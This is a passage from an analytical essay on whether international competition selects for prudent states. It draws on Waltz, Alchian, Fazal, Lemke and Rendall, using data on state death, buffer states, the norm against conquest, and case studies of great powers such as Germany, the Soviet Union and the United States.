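Real markets leave much inefficiency in place. Chad Syverson reported in a 2011 survey of the research that, within narrowly defined American manufacturing industries, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity made on average almost twice as much from the same measured inputs as a plant at the 10th percentile. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow had found gaps of more than five to one in China and India.

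Productivity in these studies is the output that measured inputs don't explain, so it includes the effects of better machines and luck as well as good management. Surveys of management practices address the question more directly. Nicholas Bloom and several colleagues, working with the US Census Bureau, surveyed roughly 35,000 manufacturing plants in 2010 and again in 2015 about how they set targets, monitored production and rewarded or dismissed staff. Practices varied widely and accounted for more than a fifth of the variation in productivity. About 40 percent of the variation in practices was between plants that belonged to the same firm, which suggests that some firms don't copy better practices even from their own plants.

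An experiment in India gives better evidence that bad management was causing the losses. Bloom and other colleagues arranged free consulting for randomly chosen plants at large textile firms near Mumbai and compared them with similar plants that got much less help. The consultants introduced ordinary practices such as recording defects, maintaining machines on a schedule and keeping track of stock. Productivity rose by 17 percent in the first year. The owners stood to profit from these practices, but many had not heard of them or did not believe they would pay.

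These findings are consistent with Alchian's argument, which was only that the relatively better firms would do better. Research on American plants supports him, since the less productive ones are more likely to close. But the findings on cotton firms weigh heavily against the stronger claim that competition soon leaves only well-run firms, because these firms did not count their yarn even though the market for cotton cloth has existed for centuries.

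### The arithmetic of firm and state deaths

Firms close far more often than states disappear. The political scientist Jason Sharman puts the annual death rate above one in ten for American firms and below one in a thousand for states since 1815, a difference of more than a hundredfold.

The difference greatly affects how fast selection can work. Suppose that half of all states are careful and half careless, that 0.1 percent of the careful ones and 0.2 percent of the careless ones die each year, and that new states have the same mix as existing ones. The ratio of careful to careless states then rises by about 0.1 percent a year, because careless states die more often and new states leave the ratio unchanged. For careful states to make up nine tenths of the total, the ratio has to rise from 1:1 to 9:1, which with steady compounding takes ln 9 / 0.001, or about 2,200 years.

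If careful firms die at 10 percent a year and careless ones at 20 percent, the ratio of careful to careless firms grows a hundred times as fast, and the same change takes ln 9 / 0.1, or about 22 years. Carelessness doubles the risk of death in both cases, so the difference in speed comes entirely from the overall death rate.

At the assumed rates for states, if half of all states were careful in 1648, when the Peace of Westphalia ended the Thirty Years' War, about 59 percent would be careful today. Even this overstates the change, because the assumed rates average more than Sharman's ceiling of one in a thousand. If both rates are halved, the careful share takes about 4,400 years to rise from half to nine tenths, nearly as long as recorded history.

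These figures are only illustrative, and could change for two reasons. First, Rendall notes that state deaths come in waves, around the Franco-Prussian War and the world wars. A terrible decade can eliminate as many states as several quiet centuries, though which states die may depend more on location than on prudence. Second, firms often close without having failed. A bakery may close because its owner retires, and a successful company may disappear because its founder sells it to a larger one. Selection among firms is therefore slower than their death rate suggests, but it would have to be about a hundred times slower to match selection among states.

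The assumption about new states matters most. If half of them are always careless, however well careful states do, the careful share levels off at two thirds and never reaches nine tenths, because careful states last twice as long on average. Firms level off at the same share, but sooner, because they die at higher rates. Alchian made this point when he wrote that how common a type becomes depends on its chance of appearing as well as its chance of surviving. The careful share can rise further only if the success of careful states makes new states more likely to be careful or leads existing careless states to change, which is why imitation matters so much to Waltz's argument.

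### Why states are harder to sort

An entrepreneur who thinks local restaurants are badly run can rent a room and open a better one, but someone who thinks France is badly run can't start a better country next to it. Existing states already claim almost all habitable land, and new states mostly appear when an empire collapses or a colony wins independence. Their founders may care a great deal about good government, but they rarely got the chance to found a state by showing they could govern better than their neighbors.

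A firm also gets fairly quick and clear feedback. Its accounts show within months whether it is making money, and profit pays for its growth. A defense ministry has no comparable measure. If nobody attacks for thirty years, its deterrent may have worked, or nobody may have wanted to attack. The government collects taxes either way, so it can pay for a poor foreign policy out of the earnings of a productive population.

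Alchian doubted that even firms could find the best policy by trial and error. The method works only if the searcher can tell success from failure and can reach the best position by steady improvement, without a loss on the way. He compared the searcher to a nearsighted grasshopper that climbs to the top of one rock but can't reach the top of the mound without first going down. In a changing environment, it is also hard to tell whether the last step was an improvement. Governments face both problems, and for them a loss on the way may mean losing a war.

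Badly run firms also face the threat of takeover. If a company would be worth $100 million under good managers but is worth only $60 million under its present ones, an investor can offer the shareholders $75 million and replace the managers. The shareholders gain and the factories keep running. A conqueror who wants to manage a country better usually has to fight its people, and may destroy much of its value in the process. Most governments also now regard conquest as illegal, whereas the law protects the buyer of a company.

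Even without a new owner, a firm can close a division, move to another city or go through bankruptcy, in which a court may cancel some debts and let the business start again. A state can replace its government or rewrite its constitution, sometimes quickly after a revolution, but it can't lay off its citizens or move away from its neighbors. Groups that benefit from an old policy usually stay in the country and continue to vote, lobby or hold military commands. As a result, bad practices that a new owner might remove from a firm in a year can survive several changes of government.

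The small number of states also makes chance more important. Alchian's travelers needed to be numerous and varied for some of them to find the right road. There are only about two hundred widely recognized states, and usually only a handful of great powers. Suppose three great powers are careful and three are careless, and that over a century each careful one has a 10 percent chance of falling from the top rank and each careless one a 20 percent chance. If their fates are independent, the careless group loses more members in only about 38 percent of such centuries. The groups lose equal numbers about 47 percent of the time, and the careful group loses more in the remaining 15 percent. A government that compared the two groups' losses over the last century would therefore often learn nothing about the value of being careful, or draw the wrong conclusion.

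Waltz replies that great powers resemble large firms, which seldom fail but do rise and fall in rank. Selection can then work through changes in the shares of total power held by careful and careless states, even if no state dies. If careful great powers grew one percentage point a year faster than careless ones, their share of power would go from half to nine tenths in about 220 years (ln 9 / 0.01). That is ten times as fast as selection through state deaths, but still slow.

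But this calculation assumes that careful foreign policy makes a country grow faster. Avoiding a ruinous war helps, but growth also depends on population, natural resources and how early the country industrializes, none of which has much to do with how well its leaders judge their rivals. A large country can make several foolish decisions during an industrial boom and still move up in rank, while a small country with careful leaders may stay where it is.

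## Which states have been eliminated, and why

Competition can select for prudent states only if imprudent ones die more often. If states die mainly because of their location, the survivors will be luckier but no more prudent. In *State Death in the International System*, Tanisha Fazal (2004) examined records going back to 1816 and found that states caught between two rivals died much more often than others, and that the link between a state's power and its survival was "tenuous." These findings fit poorly with Waltz's theory, under which states that arm and find allies should last longer.

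### What counts as a death

On Fazal's definition, a state dies when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. Annexation is the clearest case, but she also counts long occupations, mergers and break-ups. East Germany died in this sense when it joined West Germany in 1990, though nobody conquered it. In her *Foreign Affairs* essay *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), Fazal treats the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq as violent deaths, although the United States wanted neither country's territory. Violent deaths matter most for Waltz's argument. Peaceful ones are poor evidence about prudence, since a government may merge its country with another because its people want to.

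The count also depends on which places are considered states. Fazal's article uses a list from the Correlates of War project, which collects data on wars. The list includes countries that either had at least half a million people and diplomatic recognition, or belonged to the League of Nations or the United Nations.

Published totals differ, partly because they measure different things. The 2004 article lists 50 deaths among 202 states, or about a quarter, and 35 of the deaths were violent, according to Knowt's *State Death in the International System*, an unsigned set of study notes on the article. Fazal's 2007 book *State Death* starts from the fact that about half the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist. Both figures can be right because the states of 1816 have faced two centuries of danger, while most of today's countries appeared after 1945, when the conquest of whole states had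 nearly stopped. Including these newer countries lowers the share that died.

In her 2022 essay, Fazal writes that about a quarter of all states died violently between 1816 and 1945. If she means a quarter of the roughly 200 states that have existed since 1816, that is about 50 violent deaths, not 35. Her published revisions to the Correlates of War list of states may explain the difference, because adding small early states also adds deaths.

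Sharman's summary of Fazal's work also gives 50 violent deaths, but says 35 of those states later regained independence, which leaves 15 permanent deaths. Fazal says that about half of the states that died violently came back. At that rate, a total of 35 violent deaths would leave about 18 permanent ones, and a total of 50 would leave 25. So violence has permanently removed between 15 and 25 states in two centuries.

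Fazal finds that nationalist resistance to the conqueror is an important predictor of a state's return. But a state's return weakens selection by competition only if its old habits return too. Kuwait's ruling family returned to power about seven months after Iraq invaded in 1990. Poland disappeared in 1795 and regained independence in 1918 as a republic, with little left of its old institutions. A study of whether competition removes bad habits should probably count Poland's death as permanent.

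### States caught between rivals

To find out what raises the risk of death, Fazal used event history analysis, which medical researchers also use to study how long patients live. It estimates the hazard, roughly the chance that a state that has survived until now will die in the coming year. The model has the form

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

where h₀(t) is a baseline hazard at time t, each x is a characteristic of the state, and each b measures how much that characteristic matters. If x₁ is 1 for a state that lies between two rivals and 0 for any other, a state between rivals has exp(b₁) times the hazard of an otherwise similar state. A multiplier of 1 would mean that its location makes no difference.

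Fazal counted a state as a buffer state if it lay physically between two long-standing rivals, unless an ocean separated them. According to the Knowt notes, a buffer state's risk of violent death in any given year was about 2.4 times that of a similar state that was not a buffer. Suppose, for illustration, that an ordinary state has a 0.4 percent chance of dying violently each year. Its chance of dying this way within fifty years is then 18 percent, compared with 38 percent for a similar buffer state.

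Fazal measured power with an index of national capabilities, and alliances by whether a state had any in a given year. Neither had a statistically clear effect on violent state death. When she compared buffer states only with one another, power seemed to lower the risk of death slightly if she included peaceful deaths, but not if she counted only violent ones. Alliances made no clear difference in either case.

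A buffer state that has done nothing wrong can be eliminated because its neighbors reasoned carefully. Suppose two rivals, A and B, would both prefer that the small country between them stay independent. A would lose 3 units, in soldiers and money, by seizing it, but would lose 10 if B seized it, because B's army would then be on A's border. A does better to seize the country if it thinks there is more than a 30 percent chance that B will otherwise do so. B makes the same calculation, and each raises its estimate because it knows the other is calculating too. A promise to stay out would solve the problem if someone could enforce it, but under anarchy nobody can.

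Poland is one of Fazal's main examples, although the partitions came before her data begin. Russia, Prussia and Austria each feared what the others would gain there, and they divided the country among themselves in three steps between 1772 and 1795. A Waltzian could reasonably attribute Poland's elimination to bad government, since for much of the century a single member of its parliament could block any law. But the Poles signed an alliance with Prussia in 1790 and adopted a constitution in 1791 that strengthened their government. Russia invaded the next year, and in 1793 Prussia joined in the second partition instead of defending its ally. The Poles had done roughly what Waltz would have advised, and doing so may have hastened Poland's elimination.

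Paraguay fits Waltz's theory better. In the 1860s its ruler, Francisco Solano López, went to war with Brazil and Argentina, which were far larger. By 1870 he was dead and Paraguay had lost its independence for a time. But Paraguay also lay between the two rivals, so it is hard to separate the effect of López's recklessness from that of location.

*Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025), a chapter by the political scientist Douglas Lemke, reports strong support for the idea that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, are more likely to die, and none for the idea that territorial disputes explain it. A dispute over land might both make two neighbors rivals and lead them to attack the country between them, which would make location look more dangerous than it is. Valeriano and Van Benthuysen examined both territorial and geographic routes to state death in *When States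 Die* (2012). In *How States Die* (2025), Lemke tested the territorial explanation against Fazal's with a much larger set of cases. He also finds that buffer states lose more of their wars, which is part of the reason they die.

Buffer states sometimes survive. Siam, now Thailand, lay between British Burma and French Indochina. Its kings modernized their administration and gave up outlying land, which looks prudent. But Britain and France also agreed in 1896 to leave the center of the country alone. Siam's conduct may have made the agreement easier to reach, but the country's survival still depended on the two rivals making that agreement and keeping it.

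### States without recognition

The standard list leaves out many places that were eliminated. Britain signed treaties with Indian states such as Sindh, Nagpur and Punjab, and many Indian leaders took these treaties as recognition of statehood. But Britain never opened diplomatic missions there and later annexed all three. Fazal reports that in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, African and Asian countries that had only commercial deals with the imperial powers were eliminated more often than Latin American and Middle Eastern countries that hosted those powers' consulates and embassies.

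The sociologist David Strang had described a similar pattern in 1991, in *Anomaly and Commonplace in European Political Expansion*. Outside Europe, polities that the European powers recognized as sovereign seldom became colonies, while unrecognized ones often did. Recognition may partly reflect strength, because a European government had more reason to send an ambassador to a country that looked hard to conquer, so the pattern doesn't prove that recognition protected these polities. But if it did, a state's survival depends partly on whether other states accept it as a legitimate member of their society, a factor missing from Waltz's argument.

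Lemke drops the requirement of recognition. He counts any state-like organization that controls a populated territory as a state, and he calls the unrecognized ones territorial contenders. Somaliland, which broke away from Somalia and governs itself, is an example. He also defines state death more broadly. By his count, Somalia died in 1991, when its government collapsed. It did not die under Fazal's definition, because no other state took control of its foreign policy.

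Lemke studies many more state deaths than Fazal, so any benefit of strength should be easier to find. But Lemke finds that strength is not related to state death and that states that win conflicts do not survive longer. This weakens one possible defense of Waltz, that Fazal had too few cases.

The finding on victory is compatible with a result reported by Kristian Skrede Gleditsch, a political scientist who reviewed the book, that defeat raises the risk of death. Suppose that over ten years, 5 percent of states that stay at peace die, along with 5 percent of those that win a war and 20 percent of those that lose one. Winning then makes a state no safer than staying at peace, and starting a war with even odds of winning raises a state's risk of death from 5 percent to 12.5 percent. That would favor the cautious prudence that Waltz admires.

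Lemke's count fits Waltz's question less well in one respect, because it includes cases in which a territorial contender replaces a government. The Communist victory in China in 1949 would presumably count as a state death. Gleditsch thinks this may be reasonable but wonders which other cases should then count, since rebels without territory can also overthrow a government. A government that loses a civil war may have behaved very imprudently, but foreign rivals need not have contributed to its fall, and Waltz's premise is about the penalties that states impose on one another.

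### What the weak effect of power can hide

Strong states presumably lose fewer wars, so if defeat is dangerous, strength should help them survive. One explanation for why it doesn't is that strong states fight more wars. Suppose a weak state has a 30 percent chance of dying in any war it fights and a strong state has a 10 percent chance. If weak states fight in one decade out of ten and strong states in three, both die at a rate of 3 percent a decade, even though strength makes a state safer in each war. Strong states would be dying because of their recklessness, much as Waltz says, but we couldn't learn this from an index of power because a powerful state may be either prudent or reckless.

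States in danger have the most reason to arm and look for allies, so comparing them with safe states that did neither can make these precautions look useless. Similarly, people who take heart medicine may have more heart attacks than people who don't. Fazal's comparison among buffer states partly addresses this problem, since all of them are in dangerous locations. But some have greedier neighbors than others, and their governments probably know more about the danger than any dataset records.

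The small number of deaths also limits what Fazal could detect. If well-armed states died a third less often than others, a sample with only 35 violent deaths would probably not show it clearly. A multiplier of 2.4 is much easier to detect. Her results therefore rule out a very large benefit from strength, but not a moderate one. They also don't show whether imprudent great powers lose rank, since most of the states that died were small.

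Rare state deaths might also matter because governments fear them. Few people die at railway crossings, partly because most drivers stop for trains, and conquest might be rare partly because most governments guard against it. If so, governments should guard against it less when the danger recedes. Fazal cites the political scientist Boaz Atzili, who argues that secure borders after 1945 freed the leaders of weak states from having to defend them. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, could concentrate on enriching himself partly because he didn't need a strong army to keep his neighbors out.

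This is some evidence that the fear of conquest once made rulers more careful, although Zaire differed from older states in many other ways. But fear need not lead to the restraint that Waltz recommends. A king who watched the partition of Poland might have decided to improve his army, or equally to seize part of a weak neighbor before someone else did.

### Conquest after 1945

Fazal writes that a state disappeared every three years on average from 1816 to 1945, when there were about a third as many states as now. That is roughly one state in 200 each year. Sharman's figure of less than one in a thousand is lower because it includes the safer decades since 1945 and apparently leaves out the states that came back. The Knowt notes on Fazal's 2004 article give a multiplier of 0.06 for the years after 1945, which means a state's risk of violent death fell by about 94 percent. Even so, North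 Vietnam took over South Vietnam in 1975, and Iraq briefly annexed Kuwait.

Fazal gives much of the credit to a norm against conquest, a shared standard that states should not take one another's territory by force. The United States began to promote the norm after it had finished its own territorial expansion, and helped write it into the United Nations Charter. Governments followed the norm for different reasons, including fear of punishment and the belief that disputes over land had caused most wars. Fazal also mentions nuclear weapons and the growth of trade, which gave countries access to foreign resources without conquest.

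These explanations have different implications for Waltz's theory. If conquest declined because conquerors came to lose more than they gained, then governments were responding sensibly to incentives, as he would expect. If the norm was responsible, other states could protect a country even if its government was foolish, and could punish the conqueror, as a US-led coalition did when it drove Iraq out of Kuwait.

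The political scientist Dan Altman doubts that the norm did so much. In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), he agrees that attempts to conquer whole states became rare but finds that attempts to take parts of states remained far more common than earlier studies had recognized. Before 1945, a challenger often started a war and then tried to occupy large territories. Now it more often seizes a small area and hopes that the victim won't fight over it. Altman concludes from his new data that most of the evidence that the norm suppressed conquest "withers under investigation." For his book *Taking Territory*, he collected data on 175 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2024, according to Dartmouth's Dickey Center.

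Other recent work also complicates Fazal's account. Lemke examines the norm against conquest in *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025). According to Gleditsch, death rates after 1945 appear to have fallen more for territorial contenders than for recognized states. This is surprising, since the norm was meant to protect recognized states. Perhaps it helped contenders indirectly, because a foreign power that annexed one would also take land from the recognized state around it. *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves* (Goettlich 2025) finds a form of restraint among nineteenth-century imperial powers, which suggests that such rules were not entirely new in 1945.

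Altman and Lee (2022) argue in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* that the economic or ethnic value of a tiny piece of land usually can't explain why a government would risk war over it. They think the cause is often the career incentives of military officers, and that actors often seize territory to be seen seizing it. If they are right, many of these seizures are imprudent for the state even when they are useful to the officer. The seizures may persist because they seldom do enough damage to destroy the state or change how it promotes its officers.

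Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a more serious challenge to the norm. Fazal described it that year as the first attempt in more than thirty years to conquer an internationally recognized country outright, and she was encouraged by how quickly other governments condemned it. But in *Conquest Is Back* (March 2025), she thought the norm was crumbling. She warned that if Russia kept part of Ukraine, especially if other countries recognized the transfer, more governments might be tempted to try conquest.

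Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Legitimate land grabs* (2025) reported that an overwhelming number of United Nations members had rejected Russia's annexations, but that the initial outrage had faded. Many governments accused the United States of a double standard because it had invaded Iraq. Donald Trump's statements about acquiring Greenland, Canada, Gaza and the Panama Canal had further damaged confidence in American opposition to conquest.

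This is good evidence that support for the norm has weakened, but weaker evidence that conquest is becoming more common. According to Altman, states took small pieces of territory throughout the postwar period, so another such seizure would not show that the norm had collapsed. The successful conquest of a whole country would be a much clearer break from this pattern.

Fazal expects states that border great powers to face the highest risk of extinction if governments stop enforcing the norm against conquest. In 2022 she described Moldova, Poland and Romania, all neighbors of Ukraine, as already nervous. Of the three, only Moldova is outside NATO, so renewed conquest would be a crude test of whether allies protect a state.

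## Great powers that blundered and survived

Most of the states that have died since 1816 were small, but Waltz's theory is mainly about great powers. In his comparison of great powers to large firms, an imprudent great power seldom dies, but its mistakes can lower its rank, and other states then do more to shape international politics.

Rendall thinks this is a good reply to the objection that states rarely die, because the leading states are the ones the theory has to explain. States also lose rank often enough to matter. Sweden, Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands all dropped out of great-power competition but still exist. But the reply helps Waltz only if imprudent great powers lose rank more often than prudent ones of similar strength. The best-known blunders of the last 150 years give mixed support for this.

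### Germany and Paraguay

Germany fits Waltz's reply best. In 1914 it was the strongest state on the European continent. Four years later it had lost the First World War. The victors took about 13 percent of its European territory and all of its colonies, and limited its army to 100,000 men. Germany lost far more after its second attempt to dominate Europe. Foreign armies occupied the whole country in 1945, about a quarter of its prewar territory went to Poland and the Soviet Union, and by 1949 there were two German states.

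Germany lost because it was weaker than the coalitions it fought, but its own decisions did much to create those coalitions. Its submarine attacks on neutral shipping helped bring the United States into the First World War in 1917. In December 1941, Hitler declared war on the United States when he was already fighting Britain and the Soviet Union. Germany had the resources to defeat France, but not to defeat Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States together.

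But the penalty was not immediate. Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, annexed Austria in 1938 and defeated France in six weeks in 1940. Anyone who compared the great powers that summer would have concluded that recklessness raised a state's rank. Rendall similarly argues that extreme nationalism helped Germany and Japan mobilize their resources in the 1930s and later contributed to their defeat.

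Germany's loss of rank was also partly temporary. The country dominated the continent again less than 22 years after the armistice of 1918. After 1945, West Germany recovered economic rank, building the largest economy in western Europe in about two decades, but it never regained the old Germany's independent military power.

Paraguay was never a great power, but its war against Brazil and Argentina shows what a comparable gamble can do to a small state. Historians dispute how many Paraguayans died between 1864 and 1870, and some estimates exceed half the population. Paraguay also lost land to both neighbors, and Brazilian troops stayed until 1876. It survived partly because the victors distrusted each other. Brazil opposed Argentina's claim to the whole Chaco, the plain west of the Paraguay River. In 1878 the American president Rutherford Hayes, as arbitrator, awarded the disputed part to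 Paraguay.

Paraguay's attack on Brazil was foolish largely because Brazil was so much bigger, so it is hard to say whether folly or weakness ruined Paraguay. A state of Brazil's size could have started a similar war and lost it without being ruined.

### The United States after Vietnam and Iraq

The Vietnam War roughly fits this pattern. More than 58,000 Americans died, and North Vietnam conquered the South in 1975 anyway. The United States lost an ally, a great deal of money and some of its reputation, but it remained a superpower. The Soviet Union, the only other superpower, dissolved in 1991. Mearsheimer reports that Waltz considered American foreign policy during the Cold War often misguided, yet the United States came out of the Cold War as the strongest state.

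The 2003 invasion of Iraq led to the deaths of about 4,500 American troops and gave Iran, an American adversary, much more influence in Baghdad. Over the next twenty years, the American share of world output at market exchange rates fell from about 29 percent to about 26 percent, while China's rose from about 4 percent to about 17 percent. But China had been growing fast since the 1980s, for reasons that had little to do with Iraq. Anyone arguing that the war distracted American leaders from China would have to show what those leaders would have done differently and that it would have worked.

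### The Soviet Union and Russia

The Soviet Union lost far more than the United States did, although no foreign army had defeated it. The Communist governments of its Eastern European allies fell in 1989, and the Soviet Union itself broke up into fifteen states at the end of 1991. A dissolution counts as a state death, so this is a large exception to Waltz's comparison of great powers with big firms. Russia inherited the Soviet seat on the United Nations Security Council but only about half of the Soviet population.

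Several policies could be the mistake that caused the Soviet collapse, and they have very different implications. The war in Afghanistan is the obvious example of reckless expansion, but it killed about 15,000 Soviet soldiers, far fewer than the American deaths in Vietnam. Central planning probably did more damage. But the Soviet Union adopted it in the late 1920s and became a superpower under it, so if planning was the mistake, the penalty took about sixty years to arrive. Mikhail Gorbachev's decision shortly before the collapse not to use force to save the Eastern European governments was the opposite of reckless expansion.

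Rendall's explanation relies more on resources. He argues that the Soviet Union competed harder than the Western democracies but from a smaller material base, and that the West's greater productivity made up for its weaker efforts. This is more convincing than blaming any one foreign-policy blunder. Bad economic policy was partly responsible for low Soviet productivity, but Waltz mostly has a different kind of imprudence in mind, that of misjudging one's rivals.

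Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is closer to what he had in mind, and some of the harm to Russia came quickly. Russian forces failed to take Kyiv and withdrew from the area within weeks. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, and European countries stopped buying most of the gas Russia had piped to them. Finland joined NATO in 2023 and Sweden in 2024. Yet Russia's economy grew by about 4 percent in both 2023 and 2024, according to official figures, helped by military spending. At the end of 2024, Russia held nearly a fifth of Ukraine.

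Russia could have avoided the policy that led to these losses. Rendall argues that because Russia had a large nuclear deterrent, it is hard to see how NATO or the European Union threatened its survival enough to warrant a war. If he is right, the invasion was an imprudent way to seek security, whatever its outcome. Its effect on Russia's rank will take longer to judge, because war deaths, emigration and lost investment weaken a country gradually. An early judgment could be wrong, as it would have been for Germany in the summer of 1940.

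### What protects a state from its own mistakes

Large countries can survive more mistakes. If a failed war costs $100 billion a year, a country that produces $15 trillion a year spends less than 1 percent of its output on it, while a country that produces $500 billion spends 20 percent. A large country also depends less on its allies. The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Theories of International Relations*, contrasts Germany in 1914, which needed to keep Austria-Hungary strong and on its side, with the United States during the Cold War. When France left NATO's military arrangements, the Americans complained only slightly.

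Distance also helps great powers survive their blunders. Neither North Vietnam nor Iraq could have sent an army across an ocean to occupy Washington, whereas Germany had France on one side and Russia on the other.

Nuclear weapons give similar protection to states with dangerous neighbors. Before 1945, a great power that lost a major war could expect its enemies to occupy or disarm it, which is how Germany lost its rank twice. No government is likely to try this against a state that can destroy its cities. But nuclear weapons do not protect a state from economic decline or from its own population, since the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads when it broke up. In a nuclear world, a great power's rank probably depends more on how fast its economy grows and less on how well it judges its rivals.

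A state can also escape the consequences of its mistakes when its rivals make mistakes too, just as a runner in Alchian's example can loaf and still win if the other runners loaf. Hitler's early gambles succeeded largely because the other great powers were slow to combine against him. The United States could withstand its mistakes in Vietnam partly because its only serious rival had a failing economy.

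These cushions may also encourage mistakes. Jervis describes the view that interventions like the one in Iraq are typical of great powers without adversaries strong enough to check them. On this view, a state defines its interests more broadly as it grows more powerful, and smaller threats seem larger once its old enemies are gone. If this is right, a state is most likely to overreach when it is least likely to suffer for it. Selection would also have trouble removing the habit, because any state that replaced the leading power would be tempted to behave the same way.

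Jervis thinks there is a good argument that Al Gore, who lost the 2000 presidential election to George W. Bush, would have acted much as Bush did over Iraq. Nobody can prove this, but if it is true, replacing a reckless leader would not have prevented the invasion, and its causes lay in something more lasting about the United States or its position.

### Inferring folly from failure

Searching the records of states that lost rank for the mistake that caused it can mislead, because sound decisions fail too. Suppose great powers make 100 major decisions, 30 foolish and 70 sound, and that 60 percent of the foolish ones and 30 percent of the sound ones fail. Then 18 foolish decisions and 21 sound ones fail. Foolish decisions fail at twice the rate of sound ones in this example, but most of the failures come from sound decisions because there are more of them.

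In the Second World War, the same policy led to different results for different states. Belgium, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland all tried to stay neutral, but Germany invaded only Belgium and Norway. Rendall quotes the legal scholar John Setear, who asks whether the Swiss and the Swedes had conducted foreign policy so much better than the Belgians and the Norwegians. Geography and German war plans seem to explain more of the difference.

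Britain and the Soviet Union both failed to balance effectively against Hitler in the 1930s. Britain kept fighting after France fell, much as Waltz would advise, while Stalin ignored repeated warnings of a German attack in 1941. Both countries ended the war on the winning side, but the Soviet Union became a superpower and Britain lost most of its empire within twenty years. The Soviet Union's greater size and population are a more likely explanation for this difference than better judgment.

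Hindsight also changes what people consider foolish. E. H. Carr, one of the founders of modern realism, argued in *The Twenty Years' Crisis* that Britain lacked the strength to resist what looked like limited German expansion and should therefore appease Nazi Germany. Jervis notes that Carr cut these passages from the 1946 reprint, although they were fully consistent with realism. Carr may have changed his view because he learned how the policy ended, which Britain's leaders did not know in 1938.

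If any loss of rank counts as punishment for imprudence, Waltz's claim can't be wrong. Britain's decline would show that it had been imprudent, and the Vietnam War would have to be judged less foolish than it seemed because the United States went on to succeed. Waltz sometimes comes close to this reasoning, as when he wrote that rationality "means only that some do better than others," whether through intelligence, hard work or "dumb luck." Rational states would then do better by definition, and no historical record could count for or against the claim.

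Rendall avoids the problem by separating a state's fitness from its success. If a lion catches the faster of two gazelles, the slower one was still less fit, since it was more likely to be caught. Likewise, a state can lose rank after a prudent choice or rise after a foolish one. The claim that imprudence lowers a state's chances is then falsifiable, but testing it takes many cases.

### What would count as evidence

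A fair test has to classify decisions as rational or foolish before looking at their results, using only what governments could have known at the time. Criticism from the period is one guide. According to Jervis, realists disagreed about whether the Vietnam War was necessary, but most of them opposed the invasion of Iraq. They argued that the United States could protect itself and its allies even from a nuclear-armed Iraq, that Iraq had no conceivable reason to give nuclear weapons to terrorists, and that rebuilding the country would be difficult. By this standard, Iraq is a clearer example of folly than Vietnam. It is awkward for Waltz that the United States seems to have lost so little rank as a result of the invasion.

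The test should also include foolish decisions that turned out well and sensible ones that turned out badly. Jervis warns against studying only cases where the outcome of interest occurred. Someone who examined only fallen powers might find that all of them had overconfident generals, without noticing that the powers that rose had them too.

Finally, researchers need to compare states of similar strength, because strong states can survive losses from gambles that weak ones avoid. The invented figures below show how misleading the totals can be without this comparison.

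| States | Foolish decisions followed by loss of rank | Sensible decisions followed by loss of rank |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 6 of 30 (20%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Weak | 6 of 10 (60%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| All | 12 of 40 (30%) | 13 of 40 (33%) |

Foolish decisions double the risk of losing rank among strong states and raise it from 40 to 60 percent among weak states. They appear harmless when all states are counted together, because strong states made most of them and were protected by their strength.

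Even so, weakness matters more than folly in this example, where a sensible weak state is twice as likely to lose rank as a foolish strong one. If the real figures looked like this, Waltz would be right that imprudence harms states, but the top ranks would still be held by large states, prudent or not. For competition to favor prudent great powers, folly's effect on the risk of losing rank would have to be large compared with the usual effect of weakness.

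Knowing how the losses came about would also help. If a state lost rank because rivals responded to a particular decision by forming a coalition, winning a war or cutting off trade, that would support Waltz's account, as it does for Germany. But little of the decline could be attributed to folly if the state fell behind at about the rate expected from its population and earlier growth.

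## Whether competition rewards influence instead of security

Waltz's reply that great powers lose rank even though they seldom die is awkward for his own theory. If competition decides rank, it will favor whatever wins rank, which may not be what keeps a state safe. Rendall builds his theory on this difference. He argues that survival is fairly easy, since countries as different as Norway, Niger and North Korea manage it, but that becoming and remaining a great power is hard.

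States have often become great powers by expanding, which is risky. States whose beliefs and institutions push them to expand should therefore be more common among great powers than among states in general, even if many other such states fail. Great powers also have the most influence on international politics, so their behavior matters more than the average state's. Rendall compares them to giant firms like Walmart, which define the market even though corner shops outnumber them.

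Leaders don't have to want influence for this to happen. Rendall borrows an example from the economist Joseph Schumpeter's 1919 work on imperialism. Schumpeter thought a seventh-century Arab warrior, if asked why he fought, would have answered that God and his Prophet willed it. Rendall therefore claims only that great powers behave as if they were maximizing their influence.

### Fitness as expected influence

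Biologists commonly define an organism's fitness as its propensity to survive and reproduce. Rendall defines a state's fitness as its expected influence over international relations, roughly the influence its traits would bring it on average if luck evened out. He prefers influence to power because states don't always use the power they have. Between the world wars, for example, the United States had far more power than influence. States can also have influence without meaning to, and Rendall thinks most great powers' accidents matter too much to leave out.

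A state's influence also grows when others copy it. Revolutionary France used nationalism to mobilize its people and conquered half of Europe under Napoleon. Germans copied French nationalism, and a united Germany then surpassed France. Rendall concludes that nationalism both raised and lowered French influence, and that its greatest effect may have been to prepare the way for Germany's rise.

Rendall's definition of fitness can sound circular, as if the most influential states were the fittest and were influential because they were fit. He avoids this by distinguishing fitness from success, as in his example of the two gazelles. A state's fitness also has to come from facts other than its influence, just as a wine glass is fragile because of its structure. Rendall mentions material traits such as coal, institutions that mobilize resources, and "volitional" traits, which affect what a state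 wants.

Some critics object that influence exists only between particular pairs of states, so no state can be fitter than the rest overall. Rendall responds by comparing states to baseball teams. Team A may usually beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A, but one team can still have the best chance of winning the most games over a season. This is a good answer, but which team is best then depends on the schedule. A would do badly if most of the league played like C. Likewise, whether a trait gains or loses a state influence may depend on which rivals it faces.

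### Sweden, Prussia and the casino

Rendall's main historical comparison is between Sweden, which was a great power in 1700, and Prussia, which was not yet one. By 1721 Sweden had lost most of its Baltic empire, and it gradually stopped competing. It lost Finland to Russia in 1809 but has not fought a war since 1814. Prussia kept competing and nearly perished twice. Russia's sudden withdrawal from the Seven Years' War saved it in 1762, and Napoleon took about half its territory in 1807. Prussia later united Germany, which twice tried to dominate Europe and ended up divided.

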